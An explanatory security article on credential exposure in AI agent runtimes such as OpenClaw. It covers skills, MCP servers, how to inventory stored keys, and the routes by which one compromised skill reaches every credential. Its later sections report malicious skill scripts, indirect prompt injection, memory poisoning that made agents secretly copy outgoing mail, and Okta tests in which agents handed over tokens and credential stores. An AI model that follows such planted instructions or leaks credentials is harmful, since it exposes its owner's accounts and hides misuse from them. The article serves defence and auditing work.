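# How one compromised skill exposes every credential an AI agent holds, and how to limit it

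## AI agents, skills and the credentials they use

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. If a user asks to reschedule a meeting, a chatbot can draft an email for the user to send, while an agent with access to the user's calendar and mailbox can change the entry and send the message itself. To do this, the agent needs credentials, which are anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, key or token. The agent runtime is the software that runs the agent, loads its add-ons and holds or fetches its credentials. Two well-known runtimes are OpenClaw, which is open source, and Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

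People extend these runtimes with skills, installable add-ons made of written instructions for the model and often some scripts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, counted 170,226 skills on a single marketplace in February 2026. Most skills do something narrow, such as filling in PDF forms. But the runtime may hold credentials for a person's mail, files, code and cloud accounts, and a skill usually runs with access to all of them. So a single malicious or hijacked skill can expose accounts unrelated to its task.

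### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a user types "move my meeting and tell the client". A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a network connection itself. The runtime therefore sends the model the request along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a formal definition of the inputs it accepts. Many runtimes build that list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Programs that offer tools through MCP are called MCP servers. According to the project's overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the application combines the tools from every connected server into one registry for the model.

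The model outputs a structured request to search the calendar. The runtime sends the request to the calendar's MCP server and returns the result to the model as more text. The result includes the meeting and the client's address. The model then requests a second call to change the meeting time, and a third to a mail tool to send the client a short message.

Each of these calls needs a credential. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification covers servers that a runtime reaches over the web. It requires every request that uses its authorization scheme to include an access token, on a header line beginning "Authorization: Bearer". Whoever holds a bearer token can use it. The server must check that the token is valid and was issued for that server, and it refuses the call if the token does not permit the action. The request does not record why the model asked for the change,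 so if a sentence in somebody's email had prompted the model to move the meeting, the calendar service would have received the same call with the same token.

To complete this small task, one program used two services and two tokens. Neither token had to be in the model's context, because the runtime can attach them to requests.

### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md, according to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open format that OpenClaw also follows. SKILL.md starts with a short header giving the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

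Agents load skills in stages to save space in the model's working text. At startup, the model gets only each skill's name and description, roughly 100 tokens per skill (these are word fragments, not access tokens). When a task seems to call for a skill, the agent loads all of SKILL.md, and it opens the other files only if it needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a PDF skill that works this way. Its SKILL.md points to a separate file about forms, which the model reads only when it has a form to fill in. The folder also includes a Python script that extracts the form's fields, and the model can run the script without reading it.

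That last convenience is also a risk, because a model can read a harmless-looking SKILL.md without checking the code beside it. The text in SKILL.md is risky too, because the model treats it as instructions. Anthropic warns in the same article that a malicious skill may direct the agent to send data out or take actions the user never intended.

The standard header has no field for the credentials a skill needs. An experimental field can list tools the skill is pre-approved to use, though support for it varies between agents. OpenClaw adds its own field for the keys a skill requires, but this only determines whether the skill loads, so a skill that lists one key can still try to read others.

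A single command, `openclaw skills install` followed by a skill's name, copies the skill's folder from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, into the agent's workspace. An extra option puts the skill in a shared folder instead, where every OpenClaw agent on the machine can normally see it. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page, anyone with a sufficiently old GitHub account can publish to the registry, which runs automated checks on uploads. The cloud company Vercel operates skills.sh, a directory that works across products. Vercel's *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem* lists 17 agents that its installer had already served, including Claude Code, Cursor and Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then called. Partner firms audit the skills in the directory, but Vercel's *About skills.sh* says the company cannot guarantee the security of every one.

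### How MCP servers and hosted connectors differ from skills

All three are tool connections, which let an agent act on an outside service. They differ in where the code runs and who holds the credential.

A skill's instructions go into the model's working text, and its scripts run wherever the runtime executes commands, often on the user's own computer. A skill has no program of its own that stays running, whereas an MCP server is a separate program that answers calls, either locally on the user's machine or remotely on the provider's. Chen and colleagues contrast skills with protocols like MCP, in which a server passes each call through an authorization layer. That contrast is fair for remote servers but much weaker for local ones. Under the MCP specification, servers that use the standard local transport should take their credentials "from the environment", meaning the settings a program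 receives from whatever started it. A malicious local MCP server is ordinary code on the user's machine, so without a sandbox it can read much the same files as a malicious script in a skill.

A hosted connector is a remote MCP server that the user adds through an AI company's app. According to Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* page, Claude users sign in to each connector separately, and its permissions mirror their own on the outside service. The calls come from the company's servers, not the user's machine, according to Anthropic's support pages. The token for the service therefore doesn't have to be stored on the user's computer, where a skill's script could copy it. This protection is limited because, if the same agent has both the skill and the connector, the skill can still include instructions to use the connector, and the model's call will go through with the user's full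 permissions.

### The kinds of credential

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. The application opens the service's login page in a browser, where the user logs in and approves the request. The service's authorization server then issues the application an access token. It often also issues a refresh token, which the application can later exchange for new access tokens without involving the user.

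An access token has a scope, the list of actions it permits. In one example from the MCP specification, a client whose token does not cover writing to files gets a refusal that names the missing scope, "files:write". The client should then request a new token that covers the missing scope plus everything it had requested before, so scopes tend to accumulate. An agent that began with permission to read files may, after some weeks and several approvals, hold a token that also lets it change them.

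The lifetimes in this table are typical ones, and each service sets its own.

| Credential | What it proves | How long it lasts | Does its holder face a second login step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The holder knows the account's secret | Until the owner changes it | Yes, if the account has one switched on |
| API key | A program's request belongs to a registered account or project | Often until someone revokes it | No |
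| OAuth access token | A user allowed an application certain actions | Minutes to hours | No; the user passed it when approving access |
| OAuth refresh token | The application may fetch new access tokens | Weeks, months or until revocation | No |
| SSH private key | The holder has the secret half of a key pair that a server trusts | No expiry by default | Usually not; a passphrase protects only the key file |
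| Session cookie | This browser has already logged in | Minutes to weeks | No; the user passed it at login |

Only the password normally triggers a second step, such as entering a code from a phone. The other credentials are either issued after the user has passed that step or used by programs, which can't enter a code from a phone. Two-factor authentication is therefore a good defence against a stolen password but does little against a stolen refresh token or cookie. However, some services tie a cookie to one device or ask the user to log in again before a sensitive change, and an administrator can configure an SSH server to require a second factor.

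Most of these credentials are also persistent, meaning they keep working after the agent closes, until they expire or someone revokes them. A thief who copies an API key on Monday can still use it on Friday from another country, unless the service restricts where the key works.

Chen and colleagues list nine types of credential, adding database logins, encryption keys, the shared secrets that services use to verify automated messages, and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. No issuer can revoke a wallet key, so if one is stolen, the owner can only move the money before the thief does.

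### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Two older ideas from computer security explain why a skill can get at credentials it has no use for.

Ambient authority means that code can use every right of the process it runs in, without being granted each one. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro, 2003) sets out the idea in defence of systems where a program can use only the rights it has been specifically given. Most desktop software does not work that way, and Chen and colleagues apply the term to skills. For example, a weather skill might include a script that opens the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their keys. The operating system checks whether the user's account may read the file. It may, so the script gets the keys, even though nobody decided that a weather skill should have them.

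When a run begins, OpenClaw copies the keys the user has configured for particular skills into the environment of the host process, and it restores the previous environment when the run ends. During the run, keys meant for different skills are therefore in the same environment. MITRE (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, investigated OpenClaw in February 2026 and listed among its weaknesses that third-party skills "run with full agent privileges". OpenClaw's developers offer sandboxed runs and advise users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code.

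A confused deputy is a program that is misled into using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy described the problem in a 1988 essay, *The Confused Deputy*, using the example of a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. A user who had no right to access those records gave the name of the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. No one had broken into the compiler. It had permission to write to the folder, and the system had no way to check on whose behalf it was writing.

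An AI agent is unusually easy to turn into a confused deputy because it takes orders in ordinary language and reads a lot of text written by strangers. In indirect prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or an email. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies Hardy's term "confused deputy" to agents whose tools an attacker has misused in this way.

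A malicious script that exploits ambient authority can steal a key and use it elsewhere. But hiding the keys better does not stop an attacker who confuses the agent into misusing its own access, because that attacker never holds a key.

### Credential amplification and the nearest standard categories

Credential amplification, a descriptive label rather than a standard term, is the gap between the access a skill needs and the access an attacker gains by compromising it. The gap exists because the agent pools credentials. Suppose an agent has ten skills that each need a different key. If each skill could reach only its own key, hijacking one skill would expose one key. When the keys are pooled, hijacking any skill exposes all ten, so the attacker can choose the easiest target. Adding an eleventh skill with its own key gives attackers another way in and puts one more key within reach of the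 other ten skills.

The closest standard categories cover parts of this problem. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. One entry, ASI03, is Identity and Privilege Abuse, which OWASP (2025) illustrates with leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. Microsoft's short guide to the list includes "inherited credentials" under the same entry, which is very close to a skill's situation. Another entry, ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, covers tampering with the third-party tools, plugins and registries that an agent depends on.

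MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, includes two for stealing credentials through an agent. In *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration*, the attacker reads the keys and tokens the agent uses, often from configuration files where someone stored them for convenience. In *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting*, the attacker has the agent search the places its tools can reach, such as shared documents, code repositories, mail and chat, for credentials people have left there. MITRE lists both for OpenClaw. The second technique is easy to overlook when estimating what an agent exposes. For example, anyone who controls the agent can find a password that a colleague pasted into a shared document two years ago, even though it appears nowhere in the agent's settings. A third entry, *RAG Credential Harvesting*, covers secrets that end up in a database of internal documents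 that an agent searches.

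## Listing every credential an agent can reach

An agent's settings show the accounts that someone connected on purpose. The agent can often reach others, such as a cloud key in the home folder, a shopping site where the browser is still logged in, or a password that someone pasted into a chat last month. A full inventory covers five places: the runtime's own files, everything else the operating-system account can read, the browser profile, the access grants recorded by outside services, and logs, transcripts and backups. It helps to check them in that order, because the first three show which services to visit in the fourth and which keys to search for in the fifth.

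The list should record each credential's scope, lifetime, location and how to revoke it. It should leave out the credential's value, since a file of working keys could itself be stolen. Compiling the list by hand is better than asking the agent, because if the agent opens a key file, the file's contents go to the model provider and usually into the transcript.

### What the runtime stores

OpenClaw keeps its data on the machine that runs its Gateway, the background process that runs the agents and connects them to chat apps. By default, the data is in `~/.openclaw`, in the user's home folder. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, operators should assume that anything in this folder may contain secrets or private data. The table combines the locations listed there with those in OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, and its paths are relative to `~/.openclaw`.

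| Path | What it may hold |
|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` | The main configuration, including the Gateway's own tokens, chat tokens and provider settings |
| `.env` | Keys for model and search providers, if the user puts them there |
| `credentials/` | Logins for chat apps, such as WhatsApp's `creds.json`, and lists of who may message the agent |
| `state/openclaw.sqlite` | Shared model logins, OAuth access and refresh tokens for MCP servers, and the shared secret store |
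| `agents/<agentId>/agent/openclaw-agent.sqlite` | One agent's own model logins, sessions and transcripts |
| `agents/<agentId>/agent/codex-home/` | An account and conversation history for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
| `secrets.json` | An optional file of secrets that the configuration refers to by name |
| `sandboxes/` | Copies of files that sandboxed tools read or wrote |
| `agents/<agentId>/sessions/`, `auth-profiles.json`, `auth.json`, `credentials/oauth.json` | Transcripts and logins from older versions |

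SQLite is a database format that keeps all its data in one ordinary file. OpenClaw sets the shared database's permissions so that only the owner's account can open it, but it doesn't encrypt the secrets inside, according to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*. OpenClaw also recommends encrypting the whole disk. This protects the secrets if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off, but not from a program running under the owner's account after login, because the operating system then decrypts files for any program allowed to read them.

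The secret store has two kinds of entry. OpenClaw puts "agent-readable" entries, as plain text, in the environment of commands the agent runs on the Gateway machine, so the agent can print them or send them elsewhere. It hides the values of "protected" entries from the agent. The inventory should include both kinds because they are in the same file and, according to OpenClaw's *Secrets*, the sandbox is responsible for restricting which files an agent can read.

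When someone runs several agents, a new one may already have access to credentials. OpenClaw's *Auth credential semantics* explains that an agent without its own model login uses the main agent's.

As a quick first pass, `openclaw secrets audit --check` reports credentials left in plain text in OpenClaw's own files, but it does not cover the rest of the home folder.

### What the operating-system account can read

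An OpenClaw agent starts work in a folder called the workspace, by default `~/.openclaw/workspace`. Unless the operator turns on sandboxing, the agent can use full paths to open files elsewhere on the machine, including the main configuration file, which is one folder up from the default workspace. The second step is therefore to list the credentials in every other file that the agent's account has permission to read.

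Some credentials are kept in standard locations. Amazon's command-line tools keep keys in `~/.aws/credentials`, SSH keeps private keys in `~/.ssh`, and several older tools read passwords from `~/.netrc`. Newer tools often store credentials in known files too. Wrangler, Cloudflare's developer tool, writes its OAuth login to a plain-text file unless the user opts for an encrypted one, according to Cloudflare's *Store Wrangler's OAuth credentials in your OS keychain* (2026). NVIDIA's NemoClaw keeps the keys operators give it in `~/.nemoclaw/credentials.json`, also as plain text protected by file permissions, according to NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026).

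A search for key files misses keys held in environment variables. Many people set keys in a shell start-up file such as `~/.bashrc`, which copies them into the environment of every terminal session. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide from an open-source project, warns that a command started by the agent inherits these keys even if the agent never opens the file. On macOS and Linux, `env | cut -d= -f1` prints the names of the variables without most of their values. A Gateway that runs as a background service may have a different environment from the terminal, so the check should cover both.

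### What the browser is logged into

OpenClaw can give an agent its own browser profile, named `openclaw`, which is separate from the user's everyday browser. The profile gains access as people log into sites through it. On a Mac, OpenClaw also lets people add access by copying cookies from their normal browser into a managed profile.

Another built-in profile, `user`, attaches to the person's signed-in Chrome session. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-profile and existing-session attach*, it reuses the open tabs and logins, and someone at the computer has to approve the connection. If anyone has ever approved it, the inventory should include every site where that browser is signed in.

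Other tools leave browser profiles in less obvious places. Playwright MCP, an MCP server that controls a browser, saves cookies between sessions by default. On Linux, it stores them under `~/.cache/ms-playwright-mcp` in a separate profile for each project, according to Playwright's *Profile & State*. A developer with ten projects may therefore have ten sets of logins there.

An operator can list the logins by opening each profile and going through the site data and saved passwords in the browser's settings. The most important entries are accounts that give access to other accounts. With a live Google session, the agent can often enter any site that accepts "Sign in with Google", and with a webmail session it can receive password-reset links. Deleting an OpenClaw profile only moves its folder to the Trash, and websites will still accept the old cookies until those sessions end.

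### What outside services have on record

Most services that issue OAuth tokens list the connected applications in the user's account settings. Google has a page for third-party connections. GitHub has separate pages for OAuth apps, installed GitHub Apps, personal access tokens and SSH keys. In a team chat product, the list may cover the whole workspace, so an administrator has to check it. API keys are normally listed on a developer or billing dashboard, and some providers, including Amazon, show when each key was last used.

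This step finds access that leaves no trace on the current machine, such as a token on an old laptop or a grant to a hosted assistant that the user tried once. The entry may have an unfamiliar name, because services show the application that requested access, which could belong to the developer of an MCP server rather than to OpenClaw.

If a service lists a grant with no matching token on the machine, another device or company may still hold one. A local token with no matching grant has probably stopped working, but it's worth testing before crossing it off the list. The scope to record is the one shown on the service's page. A skill's description may say that the skill only reads mail, but the mail provider determines what the token allows.

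### Logs, transcripts and backups

OpenClaw's transcripts can include pasted secrets, the contents of files and the output of commands. OpenClaw removes recognised secrets from logs and transcripts. Operators can add their own patterns to this filter but can't switch it off. A pattern will still miss a password that looks like an ordinary word.

Current versions write transcripts to each agent's SQLite database. Older versions wrote text files under `agents/<agentId>/sessions/`, and OpenClaw's storage guide still gives that location in one paragraph, so it is safest to check both. The browser profile may also contain part of a transcript. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the web interface keeps an unencrypted snapshot there to start faster.

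Since OpenClaw *v2026.9.2*, an agent with session tools can read and search other agents' conversations on the same Gateway unless the operator narrows that access. A key pasted into a conversation with one agent may therefore be available to another agent months later.

Searching for the fixed prefixes of common key types finds many keys quickly. For example, Amazon's long-lived access key IDs begin with `AKIA`, and Slack's bot tokens begin with `xoxb-`.

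A backup of `~/.openclaw` contains a second set of working credentials, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* introduced full backups. OpenClaw advises people to keep the agent's workspace in a private Git repository but to commit nothing else from `~/.openclaw`. The default workspace is inside that folder, so the repository has to start at the workspace itself. Automatic backups also need checking, because if a sync program copies the home folder to cloud storage and the agent has a token for that storage, that token gives access to all the others.

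### Which early reports about OpenClaw still hold

Early in 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rated OpenClaw's credential storage a critical threat because it kept OAuth tokens and API keys in unencrypted JSON files. Auth0, an identity company promoting its own token service as a replacement, described a "plaintext .env model". OpenClaw's documentation from around May listed `openclaw.json`, `auth-profiles.json`, `.env` and its generated model files as places where an agent might read credentials.

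Some of the file names in those reports are out of date. OpenClaw 2.0 moved sessions and transcripts into SQLite in August, and new model logins now go there too. But the move didn't add encryption, and free tools can open SQLite files. WhatsApp logins are still in a JSON file, and keys in `.env` or `openclaw.json` still work. So if an agent has no sandbox, a program running as the owner can still read its credentials, which was the reports' central complaint. Operators can now move many keys to an outside vault, but OpenClaw doesn't require it.

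OpenClaw has fixed some problems. Before version 2026.5.28, a `.env` file in a project folder could override the user's provider credentials, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-59261* (2026), an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team. A project downloaded from a stranger could have switched the agent to the stranger's account. OpenClaw now ignores provider keys in those files. The release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.5.12-beta.5* describe another fix in May, which removed secrets from a part of tool results that the transcript filter had missed.

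A machine that has run OpenClaw since February may have both old and new credential files. `openclaw doctor --fix` imports old logins into the databases, but the command that moves keys out of the configuration never rewrites the retired login files, according to OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model*. After an upgrade, somebody should check whether `auth-profiles.json` still exists and what is left in it.

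### Coding agents and hosted assistants

The same five steps apply to other kinds of agent, but the resulting lists differ. A self-hosted assistant such as OpenClaw tends to have the widest mix of credentials, because people connect personal accounts to it and run it on a computer that holds others.

The second step matters most for a coding agent on a developer's machine, which may have few connected accounts and still reach more dangerous keys. Developers keep database passwords in project `.env` files, cloud keys in `~/.aws` and server keys in `~/.ssh`, and some of these give access to production systems. MCP configuration can also contain keys, because many local MCP servers take an API key from a settings block beside the command that starts them. Teams using Claude Code commit a project's `.mcp.json` to Git, so everyone with access to the repository can read a key typed into it.

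Claude Code stores transcripts as plain text. Anthropic warns in its documentation that if the agent reads a `.env` file or a command prints a key, the value goes into the transcript. Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default, but it doesn't delete the memory snapshots that a user can create to diagnose a fault. These snapshots contain the whole conversation and any credentials the program held at the time.

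Saved approvals can hold secrets too. When a user approves a command and picks "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that can include the text of the command, along with any password typed into it. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets leaked through such approvals in 1,994 GitHub repositories. They included database passwords, API keys and SSH credentials.

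Any `.env` files belong in the inventory even if they're listed in `.claudeignore` or a similar file. A rule that stops the agent's file reader doesn't necessarily stop a script that the agent runs. Some developers rely only on these rules, which Auth0 calls false safety.

A hosted assistant's vendor holds the tokens, so the first two steps find little on the user's computer, and the fourth finds most of the credentials. The user should check both the assistant's list of connectors and each service's list of applications, because disconnecting in one place may not remove the grant in the other. The fifth step is harder. Users can delete their chats, but they have to rely on the vendor's retention policy for logs and backups, which they can't inspect. A break-in at the vendor could also expose many customers at once.

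Some products are both a coding agent and a hosted assistant. The Claude desktop app, for example, has a coding mode. According to Anthropic, sign-ins to MCP servers made in that mode go into Claude Code's credential store, which the terminal version also uses. The app's users therefore need to follow both procedures.

### Why credentials accumulate

Convenience is the most obvious reason agents reuse existing credentials. OpenClaw 2.0's guided setup first scans the machine for existing access to AI models, including API keys and logins for Codex, ChatGPT and Claude. It then tests the one the user picks and saves it if it works. This spares people from hunting for a key, but it also means that two programs now use a login created for one.

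Default scopes are often broad because the tool's developer chooses what to request. Requesting access to the full mailbox at the start avoids a second consent screen when the tool later adds a feature. Many API keys have all of their account's rights unless the person creating them sets limits, which people trying out a new skill seldom do.

Little then prompts anyone to remove a grant. Uninstalling a skill deletes its folder, but the mail provider isn't notified, so the grant stays in place. An unused token costs nothing and causes no errors. Removing a token that is still in use breaks something immediately, so people leave any they're unsure about alone.

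### An example with 12 skills and eight credentials

Suppose the owner of a small software company runs one OpenClaw assistant on a laptop. The assistant has 12 skills and runs under the owner's normal account, without a sandbox.

| Skill | Credentials it needs |
|---|---|
| Inbox sorting | Mailbox |
| Meeting scheduling | Mailbox, calendar |
| Invoice filing | Mailbox, cloud files |
| Document search | Cloud files |
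| Daily summary | Calendar, team chat |
| Code review | Code host |
| Release notes | Code host, team chat |
| Server check | Cloud computing key |
| Web research | Search API key |
| Travel booking | Browser profile |
| PDF forms | None |
| Weather | None |

No skill needs more than two of the eight credentials. The count leaves out the model provider's key and the Gateway's own token, because every agent needs both whatever skills it has. Both belong in a real inventory, since a thief could use the key to run up a bill and the token to take control of the assistant. The browser profile counts as one credential even though it contains cookies for several sites.

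The owner's inventory looks like this. Except for the AWS folder, the paths are again relative to `~/.openclaw`.

| Credential | Scope | Lifetime | Location | Means of revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox (OAuth refresh token) | Read, send and delete all mail | Until revoked | `state/openclaw.sqlite` | Remove the app in the mail account's settings |
| Calendar (OAuth refresh token) | Read and change every calendar | Until revoked | `state/openclaw.sqlite` | Remove the app in the calendar account's settings |
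| Cloud files (OAuth refresh token) | Read, change and delete all files | Until revoked | `state/openclaw.sqlite` | Remove the app in the storage account's settings |
| Team chat (bot token) | Read and post in every channel the bot has joined | No expiry | `openclaw.json` | Replace the token or uninstall the app in the workspace's settings |
| Code host (access token) | Read and change all the company's repositories | One year | `.env` | Delete the token in the code host's settings |
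| Cloud computing key | Administer the whole cloud account | No expiry | `~/.aws/credentials` | Deactivate and then delete the key in the cloud console |
| Search API key | Run searches at the owner's expense | No expiry | `openclaw.json` | Delete the key on the provider's dashboard |
| Browser profile (session cookies) | Act as the owner on a travel site, an accounting site and the company's domain registrar | Days to weeks, often longer with regular use | Data folder of the `openclaw` browser profile | Log out of all sessions on each site |

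If the owner had checked only OpenClaw's files, they would have missed the cloud computing key. It was on the laptop for Amazon's command-line tools long before OpenClaw was installed. The server-check skill only needs to check whether the servers are running, but the key also allows deleting them.

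## Working out what one compromised skill exposes

The weather skill, one of 12 in the example, only fetches a forecast and needs no credentials. But the assistant has no sandbox, so an attacker who took over the weather skill could get at the mailbox, the code host and the cloud account just as well as one who took over the skills that use them.

A skill's reach is the set of credentials, data and actions available to whoever controls it. Reach depends mainly on the agent that loads the skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this using A for all the actions an agent can take and Dᵢ for the actions that skill i declares in its description and header. The skills format doesn't require a runtime to restrict a skill to Dᵢ, so every installed skill can direct the agent to take any action in A, declared or not. For the weather skill, Dᵢ contains little more than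 fetching a forecast, while A includes sending mail as the owner and deleting the company's servers.

Li and colleagues call this mismatch a consent gap, because the user approves Dᵢ but grants A. The approval also covers later versions of the skill, since it attaches to the skill's identity rather than the text the user read.

According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), installing a skill gives it "the standing to direct the agent". The agent gains no new rights, but the skill can direct it to use the ones it already has. The list of pre-approved tools in the skill's header doesn't limit this. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes the confirmation prompt for it and leaves every other tool available. Pandey and colleagues also found that 59% of the skills that listed any tools understated what their files could do. An operator therefore has to use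 the agent's inventory to work out what a skill can reach.

### Routes from one skill to other credentials

The most direct attack is a script that uses ambient authority to copy credentials. The weather script could send the attacker the cloud key, the `.env` file and OpenClaw's databases, then print a correct forecast. Only the forecast would enter the model's context, so nothing there would reveal the theft. Chen and colleagues found a real skill of this kind, weather-data-fetcher, which has since been removed.

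The model still has to run the script, and sometimes it refuses. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested this by planting fake, marked credentials in containers that ran OpenClaw or one of two related runtimes. They tried 406 attacks with each of five models. On NVIDIA's NemoClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 ran harmful scripts bundled with skills in 16 of 20 tasks, and GPT-5.4 ran them in 8 of the 20. The researchers say Opus ran more of them because the user had asked for the script and Opus follows instructions more readily.

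In OpenClaw, a plugin is a package of code that loads into the Gateway process, so it can run without any action by the model. The versions of OpenClaw that Niu and colleagues tested could load plugins bundled with a skill. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on both OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model the agent used.

An attacker can also exploit credentials without seeing them, by having the agent use them. For example, the weather skill's instructions could tell the agent to search the mailbox for invoices and forward them to an outside address "for backup". *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had permission to read its conversation history and to send Slack messages. The agent had earlier retrieved a GitHub issue containing a hidden instruction, which came back into its context through that history. Neither permission looks dangerous alone, but together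 they let a stranger's text reach an agent that could send messages.

Some secrets enter the model's context by accident. Developers often print values while testing a script and forget to remove the line. This does little harm on the developer's screen, but an agent runtime passes the output to the model. Chen and colleagues found that a skill called google-workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token, and they confirmed the leak in a sandbox using indirect prompt injection. An attacker who controls another skill in the same conversation, or just a web page the agent reads there, could therefore ask the model for secrets that a legitimate skill has printed.

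Finally, a skill can change the agent's memory, schedules or settings so that its influence lasts. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) explains that OpenClaw loads its persistent files at the start of every session and that the agent can edit them. A line added once can affect later work with mail, payments and files, even in sessions that never use the skill. In the tests for *ZoneClaw* (2026), researchers got false claims into the memory of agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then gave the agents unrelated tasks. In one scenario, the agent secretly copied outgoing mail to an extra recipient in 12 of 15 trials when a user started the task and in 9 of 15 when a schedule did. Whenever the attack succeeded, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to look for a problem.

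Uninstalling a compromised skill does not reverse the changes it made. Scheduled jobs in OpenClaw keep running after the chat that created them has ended. OpenClaw restricts which settings an agent can change through the built-in settings tool, but an unsandboxed skill script can bypass the tool by writing directly to `openclaw.json`. OpenClaw advises operators to treat anyone who can modify that file as a trusted operator.

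| Route | Does the attacker get a credential? | What the model has to do | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script or plugin reads files and variables | Yes | Run the script, or nothing in the case of a plugin | Revoking every credential within reach |
| Instructions steer the agent's other tools | No | Follow the instructions | Stopping the agent or removing its access |
| A script prints secrets to its output | Yes, if the agent passes them on | Repeat or send text from its context | Revoking the printed credentials |
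| The skill changes memory, schedules or settings | Not necessarily | Often, follow the planted text in later runs | Finding and removing the change |

Switching off the agent is therefore not enough if a script has already copied an API key.

### How readily agents cooperate

The routes that depend on the model following the attacker's instructions work much better against some models than others. On OpenClaw, instructions hidden in documents succeeded in 17% of Niu and colleagues' tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 67% with Gemini 3 Flash. The five models they tested date from early 2026 or before, so rates for current models may be quite different.

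An agent can also give credentials away without being told to. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe a test by their employer, the identity company Okta. The team built a website for a fictitious pie business, with an inquiry form that asked for an email address and other routine customer details. An OpenClaw agent was told only to complete the form, but its system prompt also mentioned that it had access to a credential management tool. The agent entered its entire credential store in the email field as a comma-separated list, which included passwords, API keys and GitHub access tokens.

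The test involved no malicious instructions, so it shows that an agent with a weak model can leak everything through an ordinary task. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual safety restrictions, and Kirk and Daly don't report how many times they ran the test. Okta also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells products for controlling what agents can access.

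Better-protected models also leaked secrets, though attackers had to work harder. In another of Okta's tests, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to the owner's computer. The researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account the owner used to control the agent. The attacker asked the agent to fetch an OAuth token but to keep it out of the Telegram chat for security. The agent displayed the refresh token in a terminal window. The attacker then reset the conversation and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent, which no longer had any record of displaying the token, sent the screenshot to the chat.

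On another occasion, an agent handed over the refresh token for a test Gmail account as soon as the researchers asked, and then advised them to revoke it.

A compromised skill doesn't automatically give an attacker as much control as taking over the owner's chat account would. But Li and colleagues point out that the skills format gives an active skill's instructions the same authority as an operator's. A skill could instruct the agent to take similar steps one at a time, with a harmless-sounding reason for each.

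### Counting the skill-credential pairs

The example has 12 skills and eight credentials. With ambient authority, every skill reaches every credential, which makes 12 × 8 = 96 skill-credential pairs. The skills need only 14 of those pairs, so the other 82 are surplus.

| Credential | Skills that need it | Skills that reach it without needing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 3 | 9 |
| Calendar | 2 | 10 |
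| Cloud files | 2 | 10 |
| Team chat | 2 | 10 |
| Code host | 2 | 10 |
| Cloud computing key | 1 | 11 |
| Search API key | 1 | 11 |
| Browser profile | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 14 | 82 |

The count of what a compromised skill exposes should include the browser profile, even if the browser encrypts its cookies on disk. OpenClaw warns that an agent with browser control can use any account that profile is logged in to, so a skill can have the agent open the site and use the account without stealing the cookie.

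Surplus pairs grow faster than the number of skills. If an agent has n skills and each needs one credential of its own, there are n² pairs of skill and credential. Only n of them are necessary, so n² − n are surplus. Ten skills give 90 surplus pairs and 20 give 380, so doubling the number of skills roughly quadruples the surplus.

The surplus also raises the chance that an attacker gets any particular credential. Assume, for illustration, that each skill has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. If only the server-check skill could reach the cloud key, the yearly risk to the key from skills would be 1%. When all 12 skills can reach it, the risk is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11.4%. Real skills aren't fully independent, because one publisher may control several, and a single stolen publisher account could then compromise them all.

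Removing the 82 surplus pairs wouldn't remove all the excess access, because some necessary credentials, such as the server-check skill's cloud key, allow more than the skill needs.

### Access that leads to more access

The count gives every pair the same weight, but some credentials can open accounts that aren't in the inventory. The mailbox is the clearest example, because many services email password reset links to the address on file. Someone with full access to the mailbox can request a link, use it, and delete the message before the owner sees it.

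A session cookie can let an attacker skip the second login step, and the potential damage depends on the site. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) rates the leak of browser-profile data as a medium threat, but the profile in the example is logged into the company's domain registrar. Unless the registrar requires a new login, an attacker with that session could change the records that direct the company's email. Password-reset links for every employee would then go to the attacker's server.

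The cloud key can create more users and more keys. If the owner deletes the stolen key, the new ones keep working.

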